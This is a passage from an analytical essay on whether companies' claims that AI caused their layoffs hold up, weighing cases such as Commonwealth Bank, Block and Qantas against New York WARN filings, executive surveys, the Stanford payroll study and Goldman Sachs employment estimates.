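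Both explanations can be true, because Galetti did not write that AI was doing anyone's job. But a memo that praises AI and then announces layoffs makes it easy for readers to connect the layoffs to AI. Amazon could benefit from that impression without making a claim anyone could disprove. If Jassy's account is right, AI washing is the wrong name for what Amazon did, though the memo was still misleading.

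In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls its staff had to answer. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, saying that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the roles were not redundant.

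The bank had installed a bot and may have believed that the bot made the jobs unnecessary. If so, it was wrong about its own AI rather than using AI to hide another reason. The error was discovered because the claim was specific enough to check and union members knew how busy the phones were. Office workers whose employer says only that AI is "changing how we work" have no such claim to check.

Block co-founder Jack Dorsey cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and said that a much smaller team, "using the tools we're building, can do more and do it better". The phrase "we're building" suggests that some of the tools were unfinished, so the claim was at least partly a forecast. If Block keeps up its output for a few years without rehiring or using more contractors, that will support Dorsey's claim about the tools, though it could also mean that Block had simply employed too many people. Lisa Simon,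 chief economist at the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, generally does not find the big layoff announcements credible, although Simon thinks AI has helped companies get away with hiring less.

In November 2026 the airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts as part of an AI-driven overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture. Some corporate functions will move to Accenture, mainly in India, and Qantas says AI and automation will then transform them. The Australian Services Union accused the airline of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs", as Duneja reports in *The AI layoff question* (2026). Uri Gal of the University of Sydney asked why the work first has to go to other employees if AI is making these jobs redundant.

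Qantas did not answer the charge of AI washing. It said it would keep consulting the unions and was focusing on redeploying and supporting the affected staff. One possible answer to Gal is that Accenture may be better able to automate the work than Qantas and needs to take it over first. But on the airline's timetable, the Australian jobs go when the work moves to India, before AI has transformed it. Lower wages are enough to explain the cuts, unless Qantas would have kept the work in Australia without a plan to automate it. Of the four cases, this one looks most like AI washing, though Qantas was open about the offshoring.

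### New York's empty checkbox

Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, American employers must usually give the authorities advance notice of a mass layoff. Since March 2025, New York's labour department has asked employers filing WARN notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology. By May 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

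Chance is unlikely to explain why all 160 companies left the box empty. If each had even a 5% probability of ticking it, the probability that none would is less than 1 in 3,000.

One explanation is that AI did not contribute to these layoffs. The employers gave ordinary reasons, such as lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation. New York also accounted for less than 5% of the cuts Challenger counted in the first half of 2026, so many of the companies that publicly blamed AI may never have filed there.

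Another possible explanation is that AI did contribute to the job cuts, but employers left the box empty. Employers who tick it must name a product in an official document, which unions and reporters may read. The rules are also unclear. New York's legislature had not amended the law to match the new question, so employers may think the answer is optional, or that their use of AI does not count as "automation".

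A company risks little by leaving the box empty when it is unclear whether it has to answer at all. This weakens the usual reason for trusting official forms over press releases, which is that a false answer can have consequences. The empty boxes are therefore only weak evidence that AI was not the cause, and the total alone is a poor guide to how many layoffs AI caused. I would give the result some weight against any company that told investors AI had replaced its staff and then left the box empty for the same layoffs. Finding such companies would require matching the filings with the announcements.

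A bill in the New York State Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act* (2026), would require employers to state in each notice of job losses whether AI or automation had caused them "in whole or in part". Employers would also have to describe the technology and estimate the percentage of positions affected, if they knew it. The percentage is the most useful part, since AI may be the reason for only some of a company's job cuts.

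Two other New York bills go further. One would require companies that are publicly traded or have more than 100 employees to report annually on AI's effect on hiring and staffing. The other would give workers displaced by AI a 90-day transition period with continued work, equivalent wages or retraining. Employers that wilfully broke its rules could face penalties of up to $10,000 a day. This bill might protect workers, but it would probably make the data worse, because employers would face higher costs if they admitted that AI caused a layoff. In November 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

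### Executives who deny that AI replaced anyone

By August 2026, some executives were taking care not to blame AI for job cuts. Etsy's chief executive said that 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI". Microsoft's chief people officer said that AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles the company had cut in July, and Patreon's chief executive said its 20% staff cut was not based on a belief that AI could replace people. All three added that AI was changing how their companies worked, as Axios reports in *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026).

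These denials deserve the same suspicion as the earlier boasts. Investors want evidence that spending on AI is paying off, but employees don't want to hear that their employer hopes to replace them. In an August poll, 61% of American adults expected AI to mean fewer economic opportunities for most people. An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company chose its wording to acknowledge AI's effect on skills without suggesting that AI was replacing people. That may well be true, but a company that had replaced people with AI would now have good reason to say the same.

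Challenger's count of job cuts that employers attributed to AI fell sharply at about this time, from an average of 16,100 a month from January to July 2026 to only about 2,900 a month from August to October. Total announced cuts fell by less than a third. AI can hardly have become that much less useful for three months, so either the large AI-related plans happened to fall in other months or employers had become more reluctant to name AI. In November the count rose to 20,992. Andy Challenger said that the companies naming AI now included consumer-products makers and insurers as well as technology firms, and that they were tying it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

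## What surveys and employment data show about the layoff claims

Challenger's count records only what employers say. To find out whether AI is eliminating jobs, economists survey executives, track how many people work in each occupation, analyse payroll records and look for changes in productivity. These methods can show how often AI is likely to be the reason for layoffs, and in which jobs, but they cannot establish why a particular company dismissed its staff.

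### What executives report

Executives know more than outsiders about why their firms cut jobs. They also have less reason to exaggerate in a survey that publishes only averages than on a call with investors. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

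More than 90% of respondents said that AI had not affected the number of people their firm employed over the past three years. The share was 95% in Germany, 89% in the United States and Britain, and 81% in Australia. (In the paper's February version, Yotzov and colleagues gave the overall figure as over 80%.) The average effect on employment was close to zero, at −0.09% in the United States and +0.32% in Australia.

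The same executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, cutting employment at their firms by 0.7% on average, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives predicted a 1.2% cut. Still, 63% of the sample expected no effect.

These answers are strong evidence that AI had not replaced workers on a large scale by January 2026, but weaker evidence about the companies that announce AI layoffs, which could easily be among the roughly one in ten where AI had some effect. Those companies also tend to be large. In a separate survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that larger companies expected AI to shrink their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest gains.

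### Occupations and productivity

If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the jobs most exposed to it should fall. Researchers at two policy research groups, Brookings and the Yale Budget Lab, found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Budget Lab also found that the overall mix of occupations was not changing fast enough to signal a massive shift, according to Fortune (2026). Its October 14, 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

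This method detects broad shifts well but tends to miss narrow ones. If employers stopped hiring junior programmers but kept the senior ones, the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI would barely change.

Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should be speeding up, and it saw little sign of that. The logic is sound, because a firm that produces the same output with 90 people instead of 100 has raised its output per worker by 11%. But the announced cuts are too few to test this way. The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs. If AI had fully replaced the workers in all 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on it from January to November 2026, with no loss of output, national output per worker would have risen by about 0.09%, too little to distinguish from the usual fluctuations. The argument is therefore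 evidence against mass automation, but it is almost no help in judging whether employers were honest about why they made those 142,393 cuts.

Company accounts provide more direct evidence about the claims. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds that those with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. This gives some reason to doubt companies that say a smaller team with AI now does more. But revenue per employee is a crude measure because it also changes with prices and demand, and the comparison ends before the AI systems of 2026.

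### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how well a language model could do their tasks, then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

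From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this as a 19% shortfall, because employment in the more exposed group ended 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). They found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and no widespread job displacement across the economy.

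Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% (with data to July 2025) and 16% (to September 2025). Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so they can't be compared directly with the 19% figure. By the simpler measure that the researchers now use, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, a slower rise than from 13% to 19%.

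Critics proposed other causes as soon as the study appeared. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, and others blamed overhiring by technology firms or the spread of remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations and found that leaving out technology firms and computer occupations made little difference. The table shows what happened to the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, when they allowed for other differences between the occupations.

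| Allowing for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (borderline significance) |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains little. Education is a more serious objection, because allowing for it halves the gap. Perhaps something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. But AI is also good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so allowing for education may remove part of AI's effect. The data can't show which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

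Another problem is that AI-exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. They boomed relative to other occupations during the pandemic and then fell back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the boom had reversed by November 2022, and that the relative decline continued for more than three years after that.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP records but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a gap small enough to be chance. The researchers' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Large firms and AI-exposed jobs also make up a larger share of the ADP sample than of the country as a whole, so the 19%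 figure probably overstates the national gap.

Other studies show the same pattern, with one exception. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates from the most AI-exposed college majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they had moved into lower-paying sectors. However, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found slower wage growth in those with heavy AI use, but no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford economists found nearly the opposite, that employment changed while base pay hardly did. Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, so they may have missed a fall in employment confined to the youngest workers, but that would not explain the disagreement about pay.

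Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Their best evidence that it did is that the declines are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work. Interest rates, education and remote work don't obviously explain that pattern.

### Goldman Sachs on call centres, marketing and design

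Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, who tracked AI's effect by industry, reported in August 2026 that employment in American call centres was 39% below its earlier trend. The figures for Canada and Germany were 33% and 27%, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026). Employment in software publishing, advertising and management consulting had also fallen well below trend. Goldman analysed more than 800 occupations and found that the pressure from AI was strongest among entry-level workers and small across the wider labour market, City AM reports.

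Moving call-centre work to India or the Philippines would produce much the same shortfall from trend in all three countries, so the shortfall alone does not show that AI caused it. AI is still a likely cause of some of it, since answering routine questions is one of the things chatbots do best.

Goldman's economists have become more confident over the year that AI is affecting employment. In August they described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October they also saw effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services, and in December one of them, Sarah Dong, wrote that the impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The December update lists marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs as affected (Lichtenberg, 2026,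 *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers overall.

As of June, Goldman's model put AI's net effect at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the affected industries. That is close to the 12,900 cuts a month that employers attributed to AI in Challenger's count, but the similarity doesn't show that the employers were right. Goldman's estimate includes people whom firms never hired, while Challenger counts planned cuts, some of them years away, so the totals could be similar even if they had hardly any jobs in common.

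### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

The national figures can be steady despite the losses among young workers because employers have been shrinking by hiring fewer people rather than by laying more off. In September 2026, American employers laid off 1.6 million people, or 1% of their payrolls, which is historically low. Hiring was also low, at 3.4% of payrolls. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which people who already have jobs are fairly safe but those looking for their first job struggle to find one.

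Payroll records show that the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022, and that it fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. If firms had been dismissing young staff to replace them with AI, the rate should have fallen less in the highly exposed occupations, or risen. The employment gap between the two groups opened because firms hired fewer young workers into the exposed occupations. British executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI would reduce their workforce also expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

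The affected group is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in November 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers lowers total employment by about 0.6% at most, and growth elsewhere can easily offset it.

Some firms may be hiring less before their AI can do the work. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) warns that employers may change hiring plans before they deploy any AI tools, so a study of exposed jobs can capture the effects of expectations as well as automation. This would explain how executives could report almost no effect so far while hiring in exposed jobs was already weak. Many of the missing jobs would then be a result of forecasts about AI, like layoffs by managers who expect AI to do the work soon. But expectations of AI can hardly explain the start of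 the slowdown, because Goldman dates the weaker growth in job openings to the second half of 2022, and ChatGPT launched only in November of that year.

These findings weaken the layoff claims. The best evidence that AI affects jobs concerns young people whom companies never hired, and companies seldom announce that they left a vacancy unfilled. They do announce dismissals, often of experienced staff, but the evidence that AI causes those is the weakest. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and co-authors with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

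### From national figures to one company

A small national effect doesn't prove that a particular company is lying. If software had taken over the work of all 4,000 people Block dismissed, it would have replaced about 0.0025% of American payroll jobs. Hundreds of companies could truthfully make such a claim while the national figures stayed flat.

A real effect in an occupation does not show that a particular company is telling the truth. Two call centres could each dismiss 200 people and blame AI, when one has a voice system that now takes most of its calls and the other has lost its biggest client. Both would appear in the same statistics, and the second could cite a 39% shortfall across the industry to make its excuse sound plausible. Telling them apart requires the call volumes, the client list and the record of what the software handles, which is roughly how the union caught Commonwealth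 Bank's mistake.

The statistics still help show how much proof a claim needs. Salesforce's claim that AI agents replaced thousands of customer-support staff fits Goldman's call-centre findings, so it needs less proof than a claim that AI replaced experienced managers, for whom the payroll records show no comparable decline.

In late 2025, Goldman found that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply that year, according to Fortune (2025). So on average, what companies said about AI did go along with how they hired. But a company short of money would also have reason both to stop hiring and to talk about AI.

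### How well has the scepticism of 2025 aged?

AI was not causing mass layoffs in 2025, as sceptics said at the time, and it still isn't a year later. The four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was 195,000 a week in early November 2026, the lowest on record. But the Yale Budget Lab's 2025 description of AI's effects as "largely speculative" is less accurate now. The gap for young workers has widened since then. Goldman found no link between AI exposure and employment across the economy in late 2025, but now reports a statistically significant one. Industries that use more AI have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker payroll growth.

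AI systems improved greatly during 2026, faster than evidence about their effects arrived. The executive survey ended in January and the Stanford payroll data in June. A company that says in December 2026 that software has taken over a team's work may be describing a system that did not exist when the executives were surveyed. Averages from earlier data can't refute that claim, and anyone who argues that AI isn't good enough to do the work needs to check the system the company uses.

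Goldman's economists wrote in November that the year had begun with fears of an AI-driven layoff wave, "but the layoff rate instead remained historically low". They expect about one more year of little hiring and little firing before displacement begins to have a larger effect, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*.

The reasoning is based on past recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, as Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). In August 2025, Briggs and Dong estimated 6% to 7%, also assuming that AI would raise productivity by 15%.

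Sceptics have another explanation for why AI has not caused a wave of layoffs. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology". Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat is the core task and the bun is checking and supervision. The meat is shrinking while the bun grows. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having "someone to share blame with if things go wrong".

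Narayanan's argument is about what the work requires, so it weakens as AI gets better at checking its own output. Hanania's argument doesn't depend on how good AI is, but it applies best when a firm can afford staff it doesn't need. Many firms can't in a recession, which is when Goldman expects the layoffs. The low layoff rate of 2026 is therefore consistent with both views, and only a downturn would distinguish between them.

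A downturn would also make individual layoff claims harder to judge. Firms would be losing customers while they automated, and either change alone would be enough to cause many of the dismissals.
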